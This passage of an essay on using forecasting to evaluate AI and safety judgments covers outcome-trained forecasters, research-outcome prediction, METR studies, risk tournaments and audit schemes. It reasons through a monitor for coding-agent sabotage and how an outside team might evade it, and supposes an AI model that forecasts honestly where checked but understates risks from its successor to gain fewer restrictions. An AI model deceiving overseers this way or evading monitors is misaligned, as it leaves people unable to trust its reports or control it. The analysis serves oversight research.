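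Enough outcomes can teach a model good probabilities, but they are a much poorer guide to whether its reasoning is sound, because GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same credit. Chandak and colleagues print several of their model's summaries of its own reasoning. Asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors, the model correctly answered Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence, and scored 0.91 out of 1 on the Brier part. Its explanation included the error that Rubio had been Secretary of State in 2024, though he took office in January 2025. Asked which Australian state a storm would reach, the model reasoned from old weather reports and answered Victoria, with 60% confidence. Later in training, it reasoned in much the same way from similar reports and answered Queensland, also with 60% confidence. The first answer was right and scored 0.84, while the second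 was wrong and scored −0.36.

Training on thousands of questions will discourage habits that make forecasts worse. But it can fail to remove false statements that don't affect the forecast, or bad arguments that usually lead to a good one. The summaries may not even describe how the model produced the forecast.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 150 attempts by leading AI agents to answer 30 live questions. The agents picked the right outcome about as often in attempts with flawed reasoning, such as overstated evidence, as in attempts without detected errors. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal errors of reasoning. This goes too far, because 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference and the comparison doesn't account for how confident the forecasts were.

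Their alternative is to reward the reasoning directly. A grading model, which is not given the outcome, scores the agent's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, and gives −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model's Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.198 to 0.151.

That figure also includes the effect of a new note-taking system and some training on examples. Without these, one training algorithm left the score at 0.197 and another improved it to 0.179. Chai and colleagues didn't train a version on outcomes for comparison, so they haven't shown that grading the reasoning works better. Their method also has the problem that Bowkis and colleagues described, since training can't remove mistakes that the grader misses. Testing the finished model against real outcomes is a partial safeguard, because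 training with a grader that rewarded only plausible writing would be unlikely to improve the forecasts.

### Does the skill carry over?

None of these studies tests whether training on outcomes improves judgments that never resolve, such as whether a safety argument is sound. Chandak and colleagues did find that their model became better calibrated on three standard benchmarks of factual knowledge and academic reasoning. That result is encouraging because the benchmark questions aren't about future events, though they all have answer keys.

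Chandak and colleagues came closest to a test without an answer key when they applied Paleka and Sudhir's consistency checks to questions that resolve by 2028. They report in the main text that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but their appendix table shows overall reductions of only 15% and 4%. On the betting measure, inconsistency on the negation rule rose by 46%.

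The same study gives a reason to be cautious about expecting wider transfer. In a smaller experiment, training only on free-text questions didn't improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions did little for its free-text answers. These two kinds of question are much more like each other than like a safety argument, since both ask about future events and have definite answers.

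## Predicting research results before the experiment is run

Predicting an experiment's result is much closer to judging a safety argument than predicting weather or politics is. Researchers make such predictions informally whenever they decide that one idea is promising and another isn't. Nobody can mark "promising" right or wrong, but an experiment can show which of two ideas does better on a stated test.

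### Which of two ideas will win?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a project separate from ICM, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned conference papers into questions of this kind. Each question states a research goal, such as getting a language model to comply with harmful requests, and describes two methods. The forecaster has to pick the method that came out ahead on more benchmarks, by however small a margin. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They compared methods only within a single paper, because separate papers may test under different conditions.

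A language model extracted the pairs, and 16 students checked them against the original papers. The share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of checking. The final test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The training set had another 6,000 pairs.

The forecasting system is a version of GPT-4.1 that first searches for related papers from before the cutoff. It answers every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and gets credit only if both answers are right. This builds a consistency check into the score, so the score expected from guessing depends on whether the guesses are consistent. Picking one idea at random and keeping it for both orderings scores 50% on average, while guessing separately for each ordering scores 25%.

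| Forecaster | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search, no training | 1,585 pairs | 51.9% |
| The same, trained on outcomes | 1,585 pairs | 77.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 language-processing pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | the same 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | the same 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, as no better than random, but this may understate their ability. A model that gave the same answer in both orders for 65% of pairs, and was right on 80% of those, would also score 52%.

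The 25 experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Each expert agreed with the majority on 75% of the pairs, only six points above the 69% at which five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority. The system got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the majority vote did, and two more than the best experts. The researchers picked those experts by their results on the same pairs, which inflates the experts' score.

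The system may already have seen published results, so the unpublished ideas are the cleaner test. An AI agent had generated about half of the 35 ideas and human researchers the rest, and nobody had put any of them online. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Excluding ties left 33 comparisons between an idea and its baseline, and the system predicted 21 correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result would be even weaker evidence of forecasting skill if the baseline usually won, because always choosing the baseline might then do as well.

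### Work from 2026

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also compares pairs of ideas, using results from public leaderboards. Its small trained models matched or outperformed frontier models. The paper warns that errors in the leaderboards may carry over into its labels, and it has not yet tested whether such a model would help people choose what to work on.

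Other projects have models predict a number instead of a winner. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments after reading the results of earlier experiments in the same series. To make errors comparable, the researchers divide each one by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that series. If scores have typically moved by two points and a forecast misses by one, the scaled error is 0.5. Predicting no change would usually give a scaled error of around 1. A model that forecasts well could skip experiments with predictable results and use its computing power on the uncertain ones.

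A numerical question needs a more exact rule about what to predict. The prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) defines the forecast as the median of the forecaster's expectations for one specified run, not an average over repeated runs or a best case. It also instructs the model not to infer anything from the order of the records or from the possibility that the experiment has already happened. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) includes a similar warning and withholds the outcome and any information recorded after the run.

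Results in the natural sciences look much weaker. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models about experiments published after March 2025, without web search, so they couldn't look up the papers. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts about 20%. These figures aren't comparable with the 77% above, where random guessing would score 50%. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right, which is a serious problem for a laboratory that wants to know when it can skip an experiment. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) has since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 116 laboratory tasks, 16 of them private. Agents can now spend hours reading the literature and running chemical simulations, but many of these questions can be answered only by doing the experiment.

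### A result that surprised people

In 2025 Betley, Evans and co-authors reported *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

Before publishing, the team asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had it. Owain Evans said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in this "little survey" did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, describes the respondents as experts and their surprise as a sign of an alarming gap in understanding.

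The survey guards against hindsight, since people who know a result easily convince themselves they would have predicted it. It is weaker evidence that alignment researchers forecast badly, because the team already knew the result when it ran the survey, and researchers have most reason to run such a survey when their result looks surprising. A fair test would need predictions for a whole batch of planned experiments, including those that turn out as expected.

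### Developers who expected to be faster

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collected predictions in advance for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers waited until they had these estimates before deciding, by a simulated coin toss, whether AI was allowed for each task.

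The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. The researchers also described the trial to 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted a 38% reduction, and 34 economists, who predicted 39%. They offered the experts up to $50, or $100 in some cases, and paid less as the squared error grew. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they expected AI to speed them up when it slowed them down, and after doing the work they still believed it had made them 20% faster. If Becker and colleagues had relied on the developers' own accounts, the forecasts would have looked accurate.

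This evidence comes from one result in one setting, large and mature projects that the developers knew very well. Because all 88 experts forecast the same number, their shared mistake is much weaker evidence against their forecasting ability than mistakes about 88 different results would be.

### What METR has found since

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data from a second trial, which began in August 2025, an unreliable signal. The point estimates now favour AI, with tasks taking 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9% (METR, 2026). Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI for a third of the original hourly pay, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't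 want to do unaided. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helps most, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

METR has tried other measures, which answer different questions:

- For seven of its own staff, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. The savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the author calls a soft upper bound.
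- In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. People use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth much.
- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two models on the same programming problem. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI.

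Respondents to the survey also made a forecast that can be checked later. In March 2026, they estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2, and they predicted a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare. But the outcome would be another self-report, and the first trial showed how misleading those can be. If respondents report 2.5 in 2027, their forecast will score perfectly even if they are overrating AI.

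In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic. The company's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

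This time the experts seem to have expected too little acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These reported expectations are harder to score than the 2025 forecasts, and Greenblatt's range may refer to a different quantity from the 1.9. If the account is right, though, it would have been wrong to conclude from the first trial that experts generally overrate AI.

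### Could oversight experiments use open questions?

Experiments on *scalable oversight* test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system with the right help. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Questions that resolve later would suit these experiments because neither the judge nor the AI systems could know the answer. A search of recent preprints found no oversight experiment that used such questions, though one may exist elsewhere.

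Researchers instead use questions with known answers and try to subtract what the judge already knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that earlier work also had judges answer without a debate, for comparison. If judges get 60% right alone and 75% after a debate, researchers credit the debate with the 15-point gain. This accounts for what the judges knew but not for what the debaters knew. A debate may go much better when one side remembers the correct answer than when neither does.

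The results so far are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy. People with mainstream beliefs gained the most, improving by 15.2%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when weaker judges label a stronger model's answers for training. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage. According to the paper, no known public test had shown human judges doing better under an oversight protocol than by consulting a modern frontier model.

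An experiment could use pairs of research ideas that nobody has tried yet. The judge would estimate the probability that one idea will beat the other, watch two models argue over which will win, and then estimate it again. The researchers would then test the ideas and score both forecasts. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% accuracy would take roughly 350 pairs in each of two separate groups, which is a lot of work if each idea takes 100 hours to test.

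Debate is meant to bring out what a stronger system knows and the judge doesn't. On an open question, the stronger system doesn't know the answer either, although it may have better reasons for its guess. Success in an experiment on open questions would therefore show that debate passes on good reasons, but not that it can force a dishonest system to reveal a fact.

### One safety judgment as four questions

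Suppose a developer uses a second AI model to monitor its coding agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and flags possible sabotage. In December 2026, a researcher claims that "this monitoring method will hold up on stronger models".

In this claim, the "stronger" model is the first one that the developer releases by 30 June 2027 with a score at least five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If no such model appears, the questions are void. For the tests, researchers secretly instruct the new model to sabotage some of its tasks. The monitor and its alarm threshold stay as they are today, and the first completed run of each test counts, whatever the result. The forecasts here are invented.

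| Question | Resolves "yes" if | Date (2027) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the monitor still catch sabotage? | It flags at least 400 of 500 planted attempts | 31 July | 75% |
| 2. Does it leave honest work alone? | It flags at most 40 of 2,000 honest runs | 31 July | 80% |
| 3. Does it withstand a determined opponent? | An outside team, given two weeks, finds no instructions that bring detection below half on 200 new attempts | 30 September | 60% |
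| 4. Does it depend on the written reasoning? | Hiding the reasoning makes it miss at least 100 more of the 500 attempts | 30 September | 70% |

The forecasts on the list can be checked for consistency before any of the questions resolve. If "hold up" means that the answers to the first three questions are all yes, the probability that the method holds up can't exceed 60%, the lowest of the three forecasts. It could be as low as 15%, and it would be 36% if the three answers were independent. A researcher who gives these forecasts and is also 90% sure that the method will hold up has contradicted herself.

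Much of the original judgment remains unscored even after September. A model told to sabotage its work may do so differently from one that has its own reasons and has noticed the monitor. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy judgments such as how much we can learn about uninstructed sabotage from tests of instructed sabotage.

The questions also don't settle whether catching 80% is enough, which depends on how the developer responds to alarms. If the first alarm shuts the agent down, a saboteur has a 20% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If alarms have no consequences and the agent can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 89%. And the questions cover only one stronger model, while the claim was about stronger models in general.

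### Choosing the questions

The person who writes the questions can strongly influence the verdict. In METR's survey, AI looked much more useful when the question was about speed than when it was about value. The researcher with the monitoring method could easily have written four questions that she expected her method to win.

One remedy is to have a sceptic write the questions, or to make both sides agree on them before the experiment. Another is to ask people beforehand how much each answer would change their minds. Suppose a reviewer is 60% confident that the monitor makes the agent safe enough to use, and would move to 70% after a "yes" to question 1 and to 30% after a "no". If the reviewer gives "yes" a 75% chance, these figures are consistent, since 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. If neither answer would change anyone's mind, the question isn't worth an experiment. Asking this beforehand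 lets others see and challenge the question writer's choices, although no outcome will ever show whether the reviewer's 70% and 30% were right.

A harder problem is that some kinds of research produce scoreable questions much more readily than others. Wen and colleagues had to filter out papers that aimed to understand a problem rather than to improve a score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that work on making AI more capable usually has a clear measure of success, whereas work on alignment often doesn't. Forecasters trained on questions that resolve could therefore become good at predicting the results of capabilities research long before they can do the same for alignment research.

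Averaging the scores makes this worse. Suppose questions 1, 2 and 4 resolve "yes", but the outside team beats the monitor. The forecasts above then have a Brier score of 0.138, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the method failed against a determined opponent. Testers can report important questions separately and reserve part of their budget for expensive ones. These steps help when questions are expensive or awkward to resolve, but they don't supply a resolution rule for a judgment that has none.

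A forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. Wen and colleagues' best system gives no reasons, and they call it a black box. When they trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy was only 48%. A reliable black box may be good enough for deciding which experiment to run first, but a safety argument also needs a correct explanation, because people will apply that explanation to untested models.

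Extra questions can help distinguish between some explanations. Two people might have predicted emergent misalignment for different reasons, one because they thought training on bad code damages a model generally, and the other because they thought the model learns to play a malicious assistant. Both would have been right about the main result, but they should disagree about a variation in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The code is just as bad, but writing it is no longer malicious. Evans says the misalignment mostly disappeared in that case, which favours the second explanation. Question 4 similarly helps explain the monitor's success. If the monitor catches sabotage mainly because the agent writes its plans down, it may fail once a model can plan without doing so.

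## Distant outcomes: does a good short-term record vouch for long-term judgments?

Experiments could settle all four questions about the monitoring method within nine months. But the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 will stay open long after today's decisions about AI have taken effect. People who need an answer now can give more weight to long-range estimates from forecasters who did well on questions that have already resolved.

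Trusting a forecaster's long-term judgments because of a good short-term record means inferring that the skill behind the record also works on distant questions, and that the forecaster is as candid about those questions as about ones that somebody will soon check.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast both near and distant outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts typically worked at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. Between June and October 2022, participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within three years, while others were about 2100.

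Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, and later in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much over four months. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

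A smaller follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A short-term record that could show which group to trust would settle a disagreement of more than a hundredfold.

### The questions that had resolved by 2025

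By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' forecasts on these questions.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

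| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each outcome favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. The four outcomes aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have missed all of them. Multiplying the four factors, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence.

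The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general expectation that technology changes slowly would explain the superforecasters' results on both subjects.

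Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

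### No link with views on long-term risk

The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The accurate forecasters agreed with one another about the long-term risks no more than they agreed with the inaccurate ones. Even someone who is sure that short-term skill carries over to distant questions would therefore not learn from these records whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for such questions, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

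The analysis could also have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores based on at most 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens correlations. If luck accounted for half of the variation in the scores, a real correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14.

A narrower record might be more informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on near-term questions about AI and using the results to weight their longer-range forecasts. It cites a contest on AI benchmarks that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters' predictions were still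 too low.

That is a reason to trust the researchers more about how fast AI will improve. It supports their judgments about extinction less directly. A person could have predicted the olympiad result perfectly and still believe that people will keep powerful AI under control, and no benchmark score tests that belief.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. The 22 people in the follow-up made the link between near and distant judgments explicit by looking for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about AI risk.

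### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Direct evidence about long-range forecasting skill is scarce because few people recorded suitable forecasts decades ago. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for old predictions, it found that many were too vague to score. Even a precise forecast may depend on a statistic that nobody collects any more.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 whose answers were usable. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly but do sometimes change, which gave forecasters a fair chance.

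Nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that always predicted the true frequency of change for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. On the border questions, specialists did no better than the rest, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

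*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later discussion of the study, reports that the nuclear specialists' advantage over the generalists grew with the length of the forecast. For 25-year forecasts, it gives the specialists a score of 0.97 and the generalists 0.89 on a measure of how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It adds that most of the questions may have been easy.

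So skill can last 25 years in one subject and be absent in another. The evidence is thin even for the subject where skill lasted. The researchers' significance test compares 126 combinations of country and period, but only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

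They also asked the 1997 group how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers.

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, since nobody has used one. But the two groups nearly agree about the longer periods, so the record again gives little help in choosing between views of the distant future. The specialists' lead is also fragile, because forecasters who give a catastrophe a low probability look better every year until it happens. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been worse than the other group's, at 0.85 against 0.73.

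We can check these forecasts for consistency without waiting for 2097. If the risk is the same in every decade, a 5% risk per decade adds up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century. The specialists' first and last answers fit this exactly. For the others, 13% per decade would add up to 75%, but they said 42%. This doesn't prove they made an error, because they may have expected the risk to fall, and group averages need not follow the formula exactly. On the proliferation questions too, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists' long-range answers stayed closer to the formula, and that people in general raised their estimates too little as the period grew.

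### Why good habits might stop working

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that skilled short-term forecasters could go wrong by applying the same rules of thumb to longer periods. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades. Long-range forecasters also have few chances to discover such mistakes, because each question takes so long to resolve.

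The superforecasters' results on AI look like an early case of that problem. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports two explanations from people in the field. Forecasters usually do well by starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, and AI may be a subject where this method works less well than reasoning from general theories about what more computing power achieves. Or the forecasters may have been unlucky, because a single surprise about the pace of AI would have spoiled many linked forecasts between 2022 and 2026. In that case, the usual method could work well again. The resolved tournament questions all come from the same few years, so they can't show which explanation is right.

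### AI forecasters over longer periods

AI systems have much shorter records. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend only four months ahead, and ForecastBench's three-year forecasts have yet to resolve. The Hindustan Times reports that Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead. But competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

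*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured how the accuracy of AI systems and prediction markets changes as an event approaches. Some models beat the market when the event was further off, but the market overtook them near the end because it absorbed breaking news faster. This suggests that the models' weakness was keeping up with news, which matters little for a forecast about 2050. It doesn't show that they can make such a forecast, because the lack of news is only one of the reasons the distant future is hard to predict.

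Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to forecast what came next. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes a step toward this by training a model on historical text, and tests for leakage with 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. If the model can recall events from after its cutoff, later information has reached it. Failure to recall those events doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that can't recall earlier events either may just have a poor memory.

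A model like this could forecast 1938 from 1913, and researchers could mark its answers the same day. This would be pastcasting over decades, with the usual danger that researchers choose questions because they know what happened. It would also be hard to tell how far the result applied to a modern system trained on different text.

### Accurate where somebody will check

Even if skill lasts, a forecaster may be less candid about questions that nobody will score. Tetlock and colleagues expected some of this from human specialists, who can gain from exaggerating the dangers they study. But on nuclear proliferation, specialists overestimated the risk less than other forecasters did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. However, the researchers had promised anonymity, so the forecasters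 had little to gain by impressing anyone.

An AI system with goals of its own could have more to gain from misreporting a long-term forecast. Suppose a model wants people to release its successor with few restrictions. It forecasts inflation, elections and next month's benchmark scores as well as it can, because people will check those answers and a good record earns trust. But it reports a 2% chance that its successor will cause serious harm by 2050, when its private estimate is 20%.

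We can't detect this from the model's short-term record, because a candid model with the same ability would have given identical answers to every question that people checked. The record is therefore equally likely for either model, and ten thousand more good forecasts of the same kind wouldn't change the odds between them.

Consistency checks offer limited protection. The chance of harm by 2050 can't be lower than the chance of harm by 2030, so a candid near-term answer sets a minimum for the distant one. But a model that gives 1% for 2030 can still give 2% for 2050, whatever it believes. It can also adjust its other distant forecasts to match, just as the human simulator can give consistent answers about the diamond.

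A model could behave similarly without planning to. If developers train it on outcomes when those are known and on human approval when they aren't, it may learn to predict next month accurately but tell people what they want to hear about 2050.

### Random audits

One reply is to make it impossible for the model to know which answers people will check. Suppose auditors choose 5% of its answers at random, after it has given them, and settle those questions independently. If the model believes *p* and reports *q*, its expected Brier penalty is

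0.05 × [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)].

The audit rate multiplies the whole penalty, so the penalty is still smallest when *q* equals *p*. This would be true even at an audit rate of 1%. A model that optimizes only its score should therefore answer every question honestly, including the 95% that nobody will ever settle.

The argument holds only if the model cannot guess which questions can be audited. If a laboratory asks 1,000 questions and scores the 50 that resolve within a year, it has checked 5% of the answers, but the model can identify those questions from their dates. For a question about 2100, the chance of a timely audit is zero, so the formula gives the model no reason to answer honestly.

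The reply works better for questions that are expensive but possible to settle. A laboratory could ask a model to compare 1,000 pairs of untried research ideas, then draw 50 of those pairs and run the experiments. The model would have to treat every comparison as one that might be tested. The draw must also include the important and awkward comparisons, because if a model learns that auditors always skip these, it can give any answer to them without consequence.

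The audit must also reach the correct answers. If reviewers settle the chosen questions by their own judgment, the scoring rule rewards the model for forecasting their verdict, including any errors it can predict.

A third requirement is that the model has nothing else to gain from its answers, and small temptations matter more than the basic argument suggests. Let *g* be what the model would gain by lowering a report all the way from 100% to 0%, with smaller reductions worth proportionately less. If the audit rate is *a*, the model does best by understating its probability by

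*p* − *q* = *g* / (2*a*),

as long as that doesn't take the report below zero. If *g* is 0.01, a hundredth of the worst possible Brier penalty, and the audit rate is 5%, the best understatement is ten percentage points. Squaring makes the penalty for small lies very small. Auditing 20% of answers would reduce the understatement to 2.5 points, and keeping the rate at 5% but making the penalty ten times as large would reduce it to one point.

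Auditors will also seldom catch a particular lie. Suppose the model thinks there is a 20% chance that an experiment will expose a flaw in a training method, but reports 2%. Four times out of five the experiment finds nothing, and the false report scores better than the honest one. If the model did this repeatedly, auditors would typically need about ten audited answers before the outcomes favoured 20% over 2% by a factor of 20. At an audit rate of 5%, that means about 200 questions. This may discourage a model that needs to mislead people often, but one that needs to do it only once, about an irreversible decision, could accept the risk.

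## Questions that never resolve: what-if questions and scoring by other forecasters

An audit needs an outcome to compare with the answer. If a government asks how many lives a mask mandate would save and then introduces one, nobody can observe how many people would have died that year without it. Questions about the effects of decisions are among those people most want answered, but many never resolve.

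Forecasting sites try to avoid this problem with *conditional questions*, such as "If the government mandates masks, will deaths be high?" If there is no mandate, the question is void and a prediction market refunds the bets. A forecaster still does best by stating her real conditional probability, for the same reason as in a random audit. But if the site asks one question about what happens with a mandate and another about what happens without one, only one of them will resolve, so no outcome tests the difference between the two forecasts.

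### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

Even perfect forecasts of what will happen with and without a policy can mislead someone who wants to know the policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may therefore be right to predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

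Suppose a severe wave of infection and a mild one are equally likely. The government mandates masks in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The table shows the chance of a high death toll in each case.

| | Mandate | No mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 60% | 70% |
| Mild wave | 10% | 20% |

The mandate lowers the risk by ten percentage points in either kind of wave. But the forecaster doesn't know which kind is coming, and a mandate would be evidence of a severe one. Her correct forecasts are

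if there is a mandate: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%,

if there is no mandate: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

The mandate appears to add 20 points to the risk, when it actually removes 10. Neither forecast is wrong, and both can pass the conditional-probability consistency check. Over many such waves, they would get the best score possible for someone who can't tell the kinds of wave apart. The mistake is to treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of the mandate. To find that effect, we have to weight each kind of wave at its actual 50% in both calculations, which gives a risk of 35% with a mandate and 45% without.

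If the government decided by tossing a coin, the conditional forecasts would be 35% and 45% from the start, because nobody could infer anything about the wave from the decision. This is why randomised experiments can settle causal questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) concludes that AI forecasts of such experiments are already useful, and suggests concentrating research on the topics where those forecasts are most uncertain. The paper's safeguards can't fully rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing results. Governments rarely randomise national policy, so many causal questions will never have an experiment to settle them.

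### Can AI systems answer what-if questions?

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a product guide, tells customers to use a separate function when they control the condition, because they then need a causal forecast. Finding out whether any system makes such forecasts well is harder.
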